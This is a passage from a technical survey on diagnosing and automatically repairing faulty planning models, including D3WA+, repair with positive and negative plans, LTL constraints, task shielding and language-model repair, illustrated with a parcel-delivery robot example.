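The number of facts in the answer explains most of these differences. The slow credit-card version is the only one of the four whose answer has two facts. The credit-card model has 77 non-goal facts, which make 78 sets with at most one fact but 3,004 with at most two. The car-inspection model has 23, which make 277 sets with at most two. If the search tests small sets first, the reported times come to roughly a third of a second to a second per test. The credit-card model has another 73,150 sets with exactly three facts, and testing them all would take over six hours at the faster speed. The version that timed out may have needed three facts.

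Sreedharan and colleagues did not try to optimise the search, and it could be made faster. Welt and colleagues' method of deleting facts one at a time would take only 77 tests on the credit-card model, or about a minute if the tests run at the same speed. A designer would probably prefer a slightly larger model after a minute to the smallest one after 18 minutes. Changing the planner's settings might also help, because the experiment had it look for a lowest-cost plan when the search only requires checking whether any plan exists.

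### Several faults in one file

The test with several faults used the car-inspection bot again. Sreedharan and colleagues picked nine pairs of conditions whose removal can make the model unsolvable, and built three faulty models, each missing three of those pairs. They then made the repairs themselves, using the small models as a guide.

- The first model took two repairs. The diagnosis before each took 49 and 88 seconds, and the failing model grew from 47 conditions to 51.
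- The second is the one whose third diagnosis ran out of time. The first two took 153 and 193 seconds.
- The third became solvable after one repair, following a diagnosis of 185 seconds.

The third result should worry a designer the most, although it looks like the best. The model had lost up to six conditions, and one repair was enough to make it solvable, so as many as five omissions may have remained. The test stopped there because it measured only progress towards a solvable model. A real designer would have had to find the rest by looking at the dialogue graph and asking about missing conversations, and the experiment did not cover such questions. Sreedharan and colleagues reasoned that a foil leads back to the same diagnosis and therefore has the same properties. That is fair for size and time, but it leaves open whether a designer would think of the right foil.

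### No test with designers

Sreedharan and colleagues did not test D3WA+ with designers, so we don't know whether it helps anyone find a fault faster than the old message "no solution found" did. They planned a study with experienced dialogue designers and explained why it would be hard. A designer might fail to repair a model because the explanation was poor, or because the designer never understood how D3WA turns needs and updates into a conversation. A study could at least partly separate these causes by giving two groups the same training and only one of them the diagnosis.

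No such study seems to have followed. The tool won the best demo award at ICAPS 2020, the planning conference where it first appeared, but the award reflects the opinion of researchers who watched it. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe the tool again and mention a user study of a version of RADAR, but none of D3WA+. Teixeira and Dragoni consulted experts, but about their own healthcare chatbot. They also try to avoid the original difficulty by generating the planning model from a structured description of the subject, so the author writes less of the model.

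There is little sign of wider use either. In 2019, a designer could already send a finished bot from D3WA to Watson Assistant, and Muise and colleagues wrote that IBM was starting to assess which parts of their work it could build into the product. There seems to be no public record of the diagnosis reaching customers.

Muise later helped write an open-source successor, *Plan4Dial* (De Venezia and Muise, 2023). It replaces D3WA's screens with a text file of variables, user intentions and actions, and keeps an extended version of Hovor to run the conversation. De Venezia and Muise report no user study. On their GitHub page, *dialogue planning*, the maintainers acknowledge that the approach "is not widely adopted" despite more than 40 papers, and they attribute this to the lack of an accessible and maintainable system. *Plan4Dial* makes the model easier to write, but De Venezia and Muise describe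 no way to diagnose a file that has no plan.

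## Having the computer propose a correction

D3WA+ shows the designer where a model fails, and the designer corrects it. Other programs compute the correction themselves. Bercher and colleagues call this model repair, and define it as changing a given model until it satisfies a set of constraints. Such a program has no more information about the intended model than D3WA+ has, so the designer has to supply the constraints, and many wrong corrections will satisfy a loose set.

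The parcel task allows 90 possible single edits to its actions. Each of the five actions has three lists (preconditions, add effects and delete effects), and an edit adds one of the six facts to a list or removes it if it is already there, which gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90. The revealed model is two edits away from the intended one, because unlock lacks the precondition have-key and the effect door-open.

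### When the designer only knows that a plan should exist

At a minimum, a designer wants the task to have a plan. When an agent's planner finds none, Göbelbecker and colleagues look for changes to the starting state that would make a plan possible. They call such a change an excuse, because it explains the agent's failure. They turn the search for excuses into another planning problem, which an ordinary planner can solve. A simple way to do this would be to add an action for each fact that makes the fact true before the real plan begins, with a large penalty for each use. The plan with the lowest total penalty would then contain as few changes as possible.

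In the revealed parcel model, adding any one of door-open, delivered, or at-B to the starting facts would make the task solvable, though at-B would put the robot in two places at once. An excuse like this can't repair a faulty action, but it makes sense for a robot that meets a locked door while working, because its model may be right and somebody can open the door.

A 2023 method by Gragera and colleagues looks for the fault in the actions. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026), the method needs only the unsolvable task, and it changes the actions and solves the task in one search. Bercher and colleagues add that it can only add missing effects and can't remove effects or change preconditions.

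In the parcel task, a plan becomes possible if pick-key, unlock or load is given door-open, at-B or delivered as an add effect, which makes nine possible single edits. D3WA+ displays the same three facts in its smallest failing model. One of the nine edits is half of the intended correction, and the other eight are nonsense. A program that may also remove preconditions could let the robot move through a closed door or drop the parcel at B without being there, which brings the total to 11 single edits.

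Later versions of the method accept several unsolvable tasks at once, or plans that the repaired model must allow. Even a second task helps. If the designer adds one in which the robot only has to reach B, the three edits that add delivered are ruled out, because making pick-key deliver the parcel would not make this task solvable.

### Plans that must work

Most designers can tell the program more than that the problem should be solvable, because they have some plan in mind. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) compares such a plan to a test case in programming. The designer supplies a positive plan, meaning one that should work, which the written model rejects. The program then looks for the smallest set of edits that makes the plan work. In the simplest version, it may only remove preconditions, insert add effects and remove delete effects, since every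 other edit could only make the plan harder to carry out.

The program collects conflicts. A conflict is a set of edits of which at least one is necessary. The search runs as follows:

1. Find the smallest set of edits that contains at least one edit from every conflict so far. Such a set is a hitting set. At the start there are no conflicts, so the set is empty.
2. Apply these edits and run the plan. If it works, return them as the repair.
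3. Otherwise, take the first action that can't happen and one fact f that it lacks. The new conflict contains the removal of f from that action's preconditions.
4. Go backwards through the earlier actions. For each, include the edit that makes it add f. On reaching an action that deletes f, include the removal of that delete effect too, and go no further, because anything that supplied f before this point would be undone.
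5. Add the conflict to the collection and return to step 1.

The resulting repair is always as small as possible. Any repair that works must contain at least one edit from every conflict, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set of edits that includes one from each conflict found so far. Welt and colleagues' faster search for the largest solvable model relies on the same principle.

Suppose the parcel designer supplies the plan pick-key, unlock, load, move, drop. In the first round, it fails at move, which lacks door-open. No earlier action deletes that fact, so the conflict contains four edits:

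- move no longer requires door-open
- pick-key adds door-open
- unlock adds door-open
- load adds door-open

In the second round, only four of the 90 possible edits make the plan work, compared with the 11 that make the task solvable, and the program picks any one of the four. Edits that put the robot at B without using move no longer help, because the plan includes move, and move still needs an open door. But the program has no basis for choosing unlock over the other three.

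More faults multiply the number of possible repairs. If load also lacks its effect have-parcel, the program opens the door in the second round but then fails at drop. Any of five edits resolves this second conflict: drop can stop requiring have-parcel, or one of the four actions before it can add have-parcel. Any edit for the first conflict works with any edit for the second, so there are 20 repairs of two edits each, and the program returns one of them.

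Models with variables need extra care because editing an action changes it for every object. The program matches each step of the plan to its general action and builds the conflict from edits to that action. An added condition can use only the action's own parameters, which prevents some absurd repairs, such as making one truck's drive action move a different truck.

When some preconditions require a fact to be false, an edit that helps one step may block another. Lin and colleagues handle this with conditional conflicts, of the form "if the repair contains these edits, it must also contain one of those". When the designer supplies several plans, the program computes one conflict per plan in each round.

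To test the program, Lin and colleagues damaged 38 standard planning domains. They added a precondition or an effect, or removed an effect, in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the actions. This gave 5,460 test cases, each pairing a damaged domain with a plan that should work. The program repaired all but one within half a second, and the other took over a second. About 73 per cent of the repairs it returned undid a planted error. In a second set of 243 cases, each with several plans, 76 per cent did.

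Lin and colleagues don't accept these percentages as a measure of their method. They argue that in practice a designer doesn't know what the errors are, and can say which repair they prefer but not whether it is correct. This is a fair description of the designer's position, but it is also a reason to take the percentages seriously. About a quarter of the repairs made the plan work without correcting the planted errors, and a real designer would have had no list of errors to check them against.

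A positive plan, one that must work, also reveals only the faults that stop it from working. Lin and colleagues had planted errors in the domains, but when another group reused 4,655 of these cases, the plan already worked in 1,499 of them. No positive plan can expose the parcel designer's missing have-key precondition, because adding a precondition never makes a failing plan work.

### Plans that must fail

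To expose it, the designer has to name a plan that must not work. The obvious one is unlock, load, move, drop, in which the robot opens the door without a key.

Three of the four single edits allow this plan. If move doesn't need an open door, or if unlock or load opens the door, the robot can deliver the parcel without touching the key. Only the edit that makes picking up the key open the door satisfies both demands. With that edit, the five-step plan works, the four-step plan fails at a closed door, and the unlock action has no effect.

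The designer has given the program two true facts, and it now proposes a model that is plainly wrong. In a sense, the second fact made the result worse, because without it the program might have proposed that unlock opens the door, which is half of the correction. The program can no longer propose this, since that edit alone would let the robot in without the key.

A second negative plan (pick-key, load, move, drop) rules out the magic key. No single edit is left, so the program has to look for pairs of edits. Four pairs satisfy all three demands. In each, unlock opens the door, and one action now requires have-key, which can be unlock, as intended, or load, move or drop. If it is move, for example, any robot can open the door, but only a robot with a key can drive through it. A third negative plan, in which the robot unlocks the door before picking up the key, leaves only the intended pair.

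| Demand added | Smallest repairs that remain |
|---|---|
| The task has a plan | 11 single edits |
| pick-key, unlock, load, move, drop must work | 4 single edits |
| unlock, load, move, drop must fail | 1 single edit, the wrong one |
| pick-key, load, move, drop must fail | 4 pairs |
| unlock, pick-key, load, move, drop must fail | 1 pair, the intended one |

The smallest repair may not be the one the designer intended. Preferring few edits is reasonable, because most of a nearly finished file is probably right and a large repair would throw some of it away. But the number of edits measures how far a model is from the file, not how far it is from what the designer intended. If the designer forgot two conditions, the computer will still propose a single edit whenever one satisfies the demands, however strange that edit is.

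Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, extended the earlier program to negative plans. Their version requires more than the parcel designer gave above. A negative plan has to work in the written model, and the designer must also name the first action that fails in reality. Lin and colleagues have robots in mind, where this information is available without extra work. When a robot tries to pick up an object and can't reach it, the failed action is known. Bercher and colleagues describe a related method that starts with a model that allows too much and tightens it whenever one of its plans fails in a simulator.

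Naming the action that should fail greatly narrows the possible corrections. Suppose the parcel designer has already restored door-open, so that the plan unlock, load, move, drop works in the file. If the designer says only that this plan must fail and the five-step plan must still work, have-key could be added as a precondition to any of the four actions. If the designer adds that the plan must fail at its first step, the only single edit left is to add have-key to unlock, which is the right correction.

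To build a conflict for a negative plan, the program first checks that the steps before the named action still work. If they don't, it treats those steps as a positive plan. Otherwise, it goes through all the facts and collects edits that would help stop the action. If the action requires a fact that is true at that point, the possible edits are to make an earlier action stop supplying the fact or start deleting it. If the action doesn't require the fact, the edit is to add the requirement. When that fact is already true, adding the requirement isn't enough to stop the action, and the program finds the second edit it needs in a later round.

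In the main test, Lin and colleagues introduced errors into 15 standard domains by making a randomly chosen fifth of the actions too permissive and another fifth too strict. To get the positive and negative plans, they used a planner to find plans that worked in one version of a domain but not in the other. Since several repairs can be equally small, they ran each program five times and averaged the results.

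With positive plans only, the repairs fixed an average of 26 per cent of the planted errors. Adding negative plans raised the average to 44 per cent, with increases in 14 of the 15 domains. The share of edits that fixed something fell slightly, from 70 to 67 per cent. Lin and colleagues write that this share rose in more than half of the domains, but their table shows a rise in five and a fall in seven. They attribute the falls to chance in the choice among equally small repairs.

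More plans did not guarantee a full repair. For the card game FreeCell, the program had 62 positive and 120 negative plans, more than any designer would write by hand, but it found only 55 per cent of the errors. Most repairs took less than 100 seconds, and many took less than 10.

A smaller test used more natural faults. In one version of Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks, Lin and colleagues removed the requirement that a block have nothing on top of it before the arm picks it up. In two other domains, they removed conditions about whether the robot's hand is free. With negative plans, the program undid every fault in all three domains. Without them, it found nothing to repair in two of them, because the only effect of those faults was to allow unwanted plans.

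### Plans with details left open

A complete plan can be tedious to write when every action has several arguments. A designer may know that some truck has to drive to the depot, load a crate and return, but not care which truck. An incomplete plan has variables in place of some arguments, and the repaired model must allow at least one way of filling them in. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) handles complete and incomplete plans with the same method.

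One method turns the plan into a timetable. Each effect becomes an entry that makes a fact true or false at its step, and each precondition becomes an entry that requires a fact to be true or false at its step. Each possible edit is a switch that turns an existing entry off or a new effect on. A general-purpose constraint solver then chooses values for the variables and switches so that an earlier effect gives each required fact the right value and nothing changes it before it is needed. The solver thus builds a complete set of causal links, editing the actions where a link would otherwise be missing. It first allows no edits, then one, then two, and so on, so the first repair it finds uses as few edits as possible.

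On complete plans, the new method solved 4,648 of the 4,655 reused cases within a minute, while Lin and colleagues' program solved 4,623, though the new method was usually slower. The gain was much larger for incomplete plans. With two thirds of the arguments missing, the new method solved all 440 test problems within 15 minutes, while the best earlier method that considered every repair solved 197. With all the arguments missing, the new method solved 437 and the earlier one solved 102.

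Such a plan still has to list every action in order, unlike the partial foils of D3WA+. If a chatbot designer supplied a conversation log without the bot's internal steps, the solver would try to repair the model so that the conversation works without them. The method also accepts only one positive plan and no negative ones. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot expect that support for several positive plans would be easy to add, and support for negative plans considerably harder.

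### Rules in place of examples

The parcel designer needed three negative plans to get the right repair, and found each one by noticing what was wrong with the last proposal. All three plans follow from two simple rules. The robot must pick up the key before it unlocks the door, and unlock the door before it moves.

Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, propose a framework in which the designer can state such rules directly. LTL stands for linear temporal logic, a notation for patterns over time. With ¬ for "not" and U for "until", the two parcel rules are

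¬unlock U pick-key  and  ¬move U unlock.

A designer pairs a pattern with a starting state and a goal, and chooses one of four types of constraint. A positive constraint requires every sequence of actions that matches the pattern to be a plan, and a negative constraint requires that none of them be a plan. An existential constraint requires at least one plan to match the pattern, and a universal constraint requires every plan to match it.

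If the parcel designer makes the two rules universal and adds the five-step plan as a positive example, no single edit satisfies all three. Of the 4,005 possible pairs of edits, only the intended pair does. The rules also cover plans of any length, which a list of examples can't do.

Sheng and Bercher give the example of a robot arm that must not pick up a second block before it has dropped the first. They leave the goal empty, so the rule applies to every sequence of actions the arm can perform. A designer who forgot to make the pick action occupy the hand could catch the fault this way without thinking of a specific bad plan.

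This approach is only theoretical so far. Sheng and Bercher work out how hard such repairs are to compute, but present no program that computes them. Because their patterns describe actions, not facts, the designer also can't state that the robot is never in two places at once. That rule would have excluded several absurd repairs in the parcel task. Bercher and colleagues list rules of this kind among the constraints that no repair method they know of can yet enforce.

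### Making an unwanted goal unreachable

A designer can also use a planner to check whether a model allows a forbidden situation, by making that situation the goal. Any plan the planner finds is a way for the situation to arise. In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) repair a model by changing its actions until no such plan exists, so the aim, unusually, is an unsolvable task.

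Their example is a procedure for approving applications. An application should never be both approved and escalated for review, but the planner produces a plan that submits an application, escalates it, and then approves it directly. One possible correction is to allow direct approval only if the client is safe. Another is to remove the effect that marks the application as escalated, which meets the requirement but defeats the purpose of escalating.

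The paper compares three approaches. The first lists all plans that don't visit the same state twice and computes the fewest edits that block them all. The second tries sets of edits and runs the planner after each. If the planner still finds a plan, the search continues only with edits that would block that plan. The third, without searching, picks the part of the forbidden goal that the fewest actions can bring about and deletes that effect from those actions.

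The third approach succeeded on all 90 test tasks and was the fastest. The next best, a version of the first approach that stops after 100 plans, succeeded on 49. However, on the artificial tasks in the test, the third approach made 47.8 per cent more edits than necessary.

Small repairs were not always sensible, either. In Blocksworld, some programs disabled an action by making it require that a block sit on top of itself. In another domain, one program made calibrating an instrument require that the instrument already be calibrated. Pozanco and colleagues suggest limiting the edits a program may make, which would prevent repairs like the one in Blocksworld.

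Shielding also fails to protect the plans a designer wants, which is a deeper problem. Suppose the parcel designer has restored door-open and wants to ensure delivery is impossible without the key. The designer can remove pick-key from a copy of the model and ask for edits that make delivery unreachable. One answer is to add have-key to unlock. Another is to remove delivered from the effects of drop, but then the robot can't deliver anything, with or without a key. The third approach would make this second edit. Shielding suits security questions, where blocking too much is often better than blocking too little. In ordinary modelling, the designer also needs to supply positive plans that the edits must preserve.

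### How hard the search is

The usual question about repair is whether k edits are enough to correct the model. If the designer supplies the plans, this question is NP-complete. A program can easily check a proposed repair by applying the edits and running the plans, but no known method finds a repair quickly in every case. Lin and colleagues show that the problem is this hard even when all the plans are negative.

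Bercher and colleagues report that if the designer requires only that some plan exist, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, and so probably harder than when the designer specifies more about the intended model. That extra information makes the program's work easier and its result better.

Sheng and Bercher extend the complexity analysis to rules. Every problem in the table is complete for its class. Σ₂ᵖ is a class between NP and PSPACE in which checking a proposed solution itself requires a search.

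| Type of constraint | A list of plans | Patterns of limited length | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Negative | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Existential | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| Universal | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Universal rules are hard in every column because the program has to check that no plan breaks them, which is itself a planning problem even when the rule is short.

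These classes describe the worst case, and a designer's file is rarely that hard. Lin and colleagues solve an NP-complete problem in half a second because the plans are short, the repairs contain few edits, and each conflict rules out many candidates at once. Planners routinely solve PSPACE-complete problems too. The practical difference is how long a single check takes. Running a given plan takes almost no time, but checking a universal rule requires a call to a planner for every candidate repair. A few seconds per call would be bearable for ten candidates but not for a thousand.

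For models with variables, Lin and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard, but their best upper bound is far above NP. An added condition can combine an action's parameters in a great many ways, though most actions have only a few parameters.

### A proposal or an explanation

Proposing a correction has a clear advantage over only explaining the fault where D3WA+ is weakest. D3WA+'s small model of the parcel task hides the faulty unlock action, while a repair program lists that action as one of four places to look. The repair program also works in the language of the model file. Designers from outside planning may understand that the bot never takes the lead but not know which outcome of which action to change. They would probably find it easier to recognise a correction than to invent one. Lin and colleagues imagine a dialogue in which the designer rejects implausible repairs and the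 program offers others.

Proposing a correction can also be faster than explaining the failure. Lin and colleagues' program takes less than a second, while D3WA+ can take minutes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lin and colleagues' program starts from a complete plan. Given such a plan, a tool could explain the failure just as fast by running the plan and reporting the first unmet precondition. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot point out that this report may be all the explanation a designer needs, and that it suggests corrections without choosing one.

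A repair program can only rearrange what is already in the file. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso note that existing methods change actions but don't create new ones. The designer of the car-inspection bot had forgotten an outcome in which the user asks what's next. Once D3WA+ has converted the model, that outcome is a missing action. The designer couldn't write the expected conversation as a positive plan either, because one of its steps would not exist. An explanation that the bot never gets the lead leaves the designer free to add the missing outcome.

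An explanation also commits the tool to less. "Nothing in this file opens the door" is true whatever the designer intended. "Picking up the key should open the door" is a guess, and the designer may not recognise it as one. After accepting it, the designer will probably test the model on the plans that prompted the repair, and all of them will behave as they should, since the program chose the edit for that reason. The test can't catch the error. A proposal is therefore safest when the designer reads the edit itself and asks whether it is true of the real door. (Some researchers use language models to judge how plausible an edit is, and others compare the plans that each repair would allow.)

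Each conflict in Lin and colleagues' algorithm is a set of edits, at least one of which is necessary for the plan to work. A tool could show the designer the whole conflict before choosing an edit from it. This would combine features of an explanation and a proposal, because a conflict is a proven statement about the file that also identifies particular lines. The parcel designer would see "unlock adds door-open" beside three odd alternatives and would quickly choose it. But the conflict grows with the plan, because every earlier action could in principle have supplied the missing fact. For a plan of forty steps, the list might have forty entries, and the designer would again need help deciding where to look.

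## Using language models to write and correct planning models

Search-based repair programs don't use the meanings of the names in a planning model. When the parcel designer supplied only the five-step plan, the program found four single edits that would each make it work, but had no basis for ranking "unlock opens the door" above "picking up the key opens the door". It would have found the same four edits if someone had renamed the actions a1 to a5 and the facts f1 to f6. A person can choose between them at once because people know what keys are for. Language models have learned much of the same knowledge from text, so they can estimate which of several working edits is plausible.

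### Sound edits and likely edits

Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, compared language models with search on this kind of problem. They call an edited model sound if it meets the formal requirement, for instance that the task has a plan or that a given plan works. Since many edited models are usually sound, they add a second measure, the likelihood

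P(M′ | M, U).

The likelihood of an edited model M′ is its probability given the current model M and the purpose U of the change. The best edit produces the sound model with the highest likelihood.

The same edit can be sensible for one purpose and wrong for another. Adding door-open to the starting state makes sense if the robot has no key and someone can open the door for it, but not if the designer forgot to type an effect.

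One of Caglar and colleagues' examples shows how little soundness narrows the choice. A traveller must reach a city by bus and taxi, but no route leads there. A search program lists 20 additions to the starting state that each make the trip possible. Two start a bus or taxi service between neighbouring cities, which Caglar and colleagues consider reasonable. Another 16 start a service between cities that are not neighbours, and the last two also put the traveller in a second city at the start.

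### Four ways to combine a language model with search

Caglar and colleagues describe four arrangements:

1. The language model receives the files and proposes an edit by itself. Nothing guarantees that the edit works.
2. A search program lists edits that work, and the language model picks the most reasonable one. The result is always sound, but the search may run out of time before it reaches the intended edit.
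3. The language model ranks possible edits without checking them, and a search program then looks for the most plausible combination that works. The result is again sound, but the search fails if the ranking leaves out an edit it needs.
4. The search program consults the language model at every step. Caglar and colleagues considered this too slow and did not test it.

In the third arrangement, each edit costs more than all the edits ranked above it combined, as with costs of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The search then chooses the top three edits together, at a total cost of 7, over the fourth edit alone, at a cost of 8. Lin and colleagues' repair program would choose the fourth edit alone, because it always makes as few edits as possible.

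This could save the parcel designer some work. Suppose that a language model ranks "unlock adds door-open" first and "unlock requires have-key" second. The designer demands that the five-step plan work and that the plan unlock, load, move, drop fail. The repair with the fewest edits is the magic key, where picking up the key opens the door. With ranked costs, however, the intended pair of edits costs 3, and any other repair includes an edit that costs at least 4. The designer therefore gets the right model after one negative plan instead of three, but still needs that one because the search would otherwise stop after the first edit.

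### Results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Caglar and colleagues tested the first three arrangements with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The five domains covered travel, a cleaning robot, mixing drinks, and two versions of package delivery. In each, the researchers deleted one to four starting facts from solvable tasks. They counted a fix as reasonable if it made only the kinds of changes they had decided beforehand to allow, such as marking a glass as clean instead of adding a finished drink.

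The table shows the results for GPT-4.

| Task | Arrangement | Working fixes | Reasonable fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an unsolvable task solvable (564 cases) | Language model alone | 399 | 136 |
| | Search lists, language model picks | 464 | 81 |
| | Language model ranks, search combines | 270 | 56 |
| Make a given plan work (563 cases) | Language model alone | 493 | 264 |
| | Search lists, language model picks | 258 | 164 |
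| | Language model ranks, search combines | 375 | 278 |

The figures for "search lists, language model picks" are sums of the results for the five domains. Caglar and colleagues give lower totals in both the preprint and the published version, of 198 working and 78 reasonable fixes for unsolvable tasks, and 170 working and 110 reasonable fixes for given plans. The last row is also inconsistent, because one column of domain results adds up to the 375 they report and another to only 316.

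These errors matter because Caglar and colleagues concluded, to their surprise, that the language model alone outperformed both combinations. The domain results are more mixed. For unsolvable tasks, letting the search list the options produced more working fixes than the language model alone (464 against 399), but fewer reasonable ones. For given plans, letting the language model rank the edits produced slightly more reasonable fixes (278 against 264), even by the paper's own totals.

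GPT-4 was also worse at judging plausibility than its number of working fixes suggests. Only about a third of its working fixes for unsolvable tasks were reasonable, and in the standard package-delivery domain only 1 of 65 was. When picking from lists in the travel domain, GPT-3.5 made a reasonable choice in 24 of 245 cases and GPT-4 in 63. If the other lists resembled the one with two reasonable options out of 20, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

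The study is only indirect evidence about designers' mistakes. All the edits changed the starting state, but both of the parcel designer's omissions are in an action. The prompts were also requests for reasonable changes to the world, not for corrections to a badly written file.

### Newer models and faulty actions

In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested language models on repairing preconditions and effects in 12 of the standard domains that Lin and colleagues had damaged for their experiment with negative plans. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024.

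One prompt contained only the damaged domain, with instructions to infer from the names what each action was meant to do and then list single edits with a reason for each. The other prompt also included the positive and negative plans. The table compares some of the results, in per cent, with those of search-based repair. F₁ is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, which the researchers calculated for each domain and then averaged.

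| Method | Proposed edits that were right | Planted errors corrected | F₁ | Test plans satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-based repair | 69 | 41 | 49 | 100 |
| GPT-4o, domain only | 48 | 38 | 38 | 27 |
| GLM 5.2, domain only | 93 | 83 | 87 | 82 |
| GLM 5.2, with plans | 94 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with plans | 85 | 83 | 82 | 92 |

The last three rows are for high reasoning effort, a setting in which the language model does more work before it answers. GLM 5.2 corrected twice as many planted errors as the search program, although it saw none of the plans. It could do this because the names contain information that the search program ignores. The parcel designer could find the missing have-key this way without a negative plan, because an action called "unlock" that needs no key looks suspicious.

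Language models have improved quickly at this task. At default effort and without plans, the best model released in 2025 had an F₁ of 53 per cent, and the best released in 2026 had 85 per cent. More reasoning did not always help. Without plans, DeepSeek V4 Pro's F₁ fell from 80 to 69 per cent at high effort because it proposed many more wrong edits.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher stress that none of the language models reliably satisfied all the plans, which a repair must do by definition. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, failed mostly in one domain, Thoughtful, which is based on a solitaire card game. It satisfied only 6 per cent of the plans there but 92 per cent on average across all 12 domains, so its average for the other 11 must have been at least 99 per cent. A designer can catch such failures easily, since running the plans takes almost no time. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend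 combining a language model that ranks the edits with a search program that guarantees the plans work, but they have not built this yet.

The language models may also have memorized the answers, since the domains, the damaged versions and some of their corrections are all online. A language model trained on the original Blocksworld file can restore it from memory, which would not help with a domain that a designer has just invented. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge this and call for tests on unpublished domains. They also left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading. That makes sense for a test of whether language models can use names, but designers choose bad names too, and the results don't show how well language models correct domains with such names.

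### Repair without names

Language models can also help when the names contain no information. In hierarchical planning, the designer writes methods that break large tasks into smaller ones, and the planner may use only the actions that these methods provide. The method for delivering a parcel might be "get access, load, move, drop", and the method for getting access might be "pick-key, unlock". If the designer leaves out pick-key, the planner can't produce the five-step plan "pick-key, unlock, load, move, drop".

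Lutalo and Bercher (2026), in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, use a language model to insert such missing actions, but hide all the names from it. Their program works in four steps:

1. It removes every method that could not contribute to the plan the designer wants.
2. It replaces each name with a number or a code.
3. The language model proposes actions to insert, using as few as possible.
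4. A parser checks whether the repaired methods can now produce the plan.

The program leaves out preconditions and effects, because inserting an action into a method doesn't change what any action needs or does.

Lutalo and Bercher tested this on 156 tasks, which earlier researchers had created by randomly deleting actions from methods. OpenAI's o4-mini repaired 145 of them, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b repaired 140. With a 20-minute limit, a search program that guarantees the smallest repair solved 57, and a faster version without the guarantee solved 76. o4-mini found a repair of the smallest size for 42 of the 57 tasks where that size is known. It failed more often when the plan had more than about 40 steps.

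Since the names were hidden, knowledge of the world can't explain the language model's advantage over the search programs at the same task. Part of the advantage may come from the first step, which reduced the set of methods, because the search programs had to work with the full set. Lutalo and Bercher suggest trying the older method on the reduced set.

Hiding the names also removes the basis for judging which repair is more plausible. In the parcel example, a single insertion of pick-key makes the plan possible, either in "get access" or at the start of the delivery. With names, "get access" is the obvious place. If another task also uses "get access", inserting pick-key at the start of the delivery would leave the robot without a key at the door in that other task. The test counted any repair that allowed the plan as a success, so it doesn't show how often o4-mini put the action back where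 it belonged.

Writing a hierarchical model from scratch is harder. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) consider the use of language models for this task far less advanced than for ordinary planning models, and they extend an existing software library to support it.

### From a description to a PDDL file

A designer can describe the task in English and let a language model write the PDDL. *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation* (2025) notes that, in much of the earlier research, even large closed models had limited ability to write PDDL that was correct in both form and meaning. The results of *ALPSBench* suggest that form has since become the smaller problem.

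Many systems therefore have the language model revise its first draft. According to Lutalo and Bercher, a 2023 system by Guan and colleagues did this with messages from validation programs and feedback from people. Oswald, Oblinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, automated the feedback and compared different kinds. Their process has four steps:

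1. The designer describes the setting, some of the facts and each action.
2. The language model writes one action at a time. A parser reports errors of form, and the language model has five attempts at each action.
3. A program tests the complete draft on five tasks and writes messages about what went wrong.
4. The language model receives one message and writes a new version of the domain. Steps 3 and 4 repeat up to 15 times.

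Some messages come from running plans that ought to work, and they identify an action that could not be carried out or a goal that the plan did not achieve. Others concern action landmarks, which are sets of actions such that every correct plan contains at least one action from each set. If the plans for the draft contain no action from a set, the message lists the missing actions.

Plan messages and landmark messages suit different faults. A plan that should work fails only if the draft is too strict. If the draft instead lets the robot open the door without a key, the planner may return plans without pick-key, and an action landmark can reveal this. Landmarks may also be easier for a designer to supply, because "every delivery includes picking up the key" takes less effort to write than a full plan. Oswald and colleagues found landmark messages as effective as plan messages and suggest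 that landmarks could make the method accessible to non-experts.

The test covered eight domains, including some new ones that the language models could not have memorised. Without feedback, drafts by gpt-5-mini averaged 54 per cent on a score that compares their plans with those of a reference model. Feedback raised the average to between 64 and 72 per cent, depending on the method. The number of drafts with a perfect score rose from 17 out of 160 to at most 35, so even the best method left detectable faults in nearly four out of five drafts.

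When both kinds of message were available and the program could go back to an earlier draft, gpt-5-mini wrote at least one perfect draft for every domain. This helps a designer only if they can tell which draft is perfect. The researchers compared the drafts with a correct model, which they also used to produce the plans and landmarks for the feedback. A designer with a new task has no such model and would have to supply the plans or landmarks from their own knowledge of the task.

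### The designer as a reviewer

When a language model writes the revealed model M, the designer starts with less information about it. The formal problem is the same, since M still has to match the intended model M^H. But a person who typed the parcel model could remember what unlock was supposed to do, while someone reviewing a generated model has no such memory and may not know that it contains an unlock action.

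Faults can also come from the description. If it doesn't mention that the door is locked, the language model may translate it faithfully and still leave the lock out of the planning model. If the designer then corrects only the PDDL file, the fault may return the next time the language model writes a version from the description. Revision can also undo earlier checking. In Oswald and colleagues' process, the language model produces a new domain after every message, so it may change a line that the designer has already approved. A tool could reduce this problem by showing the designer only the lines that differ from the last version.

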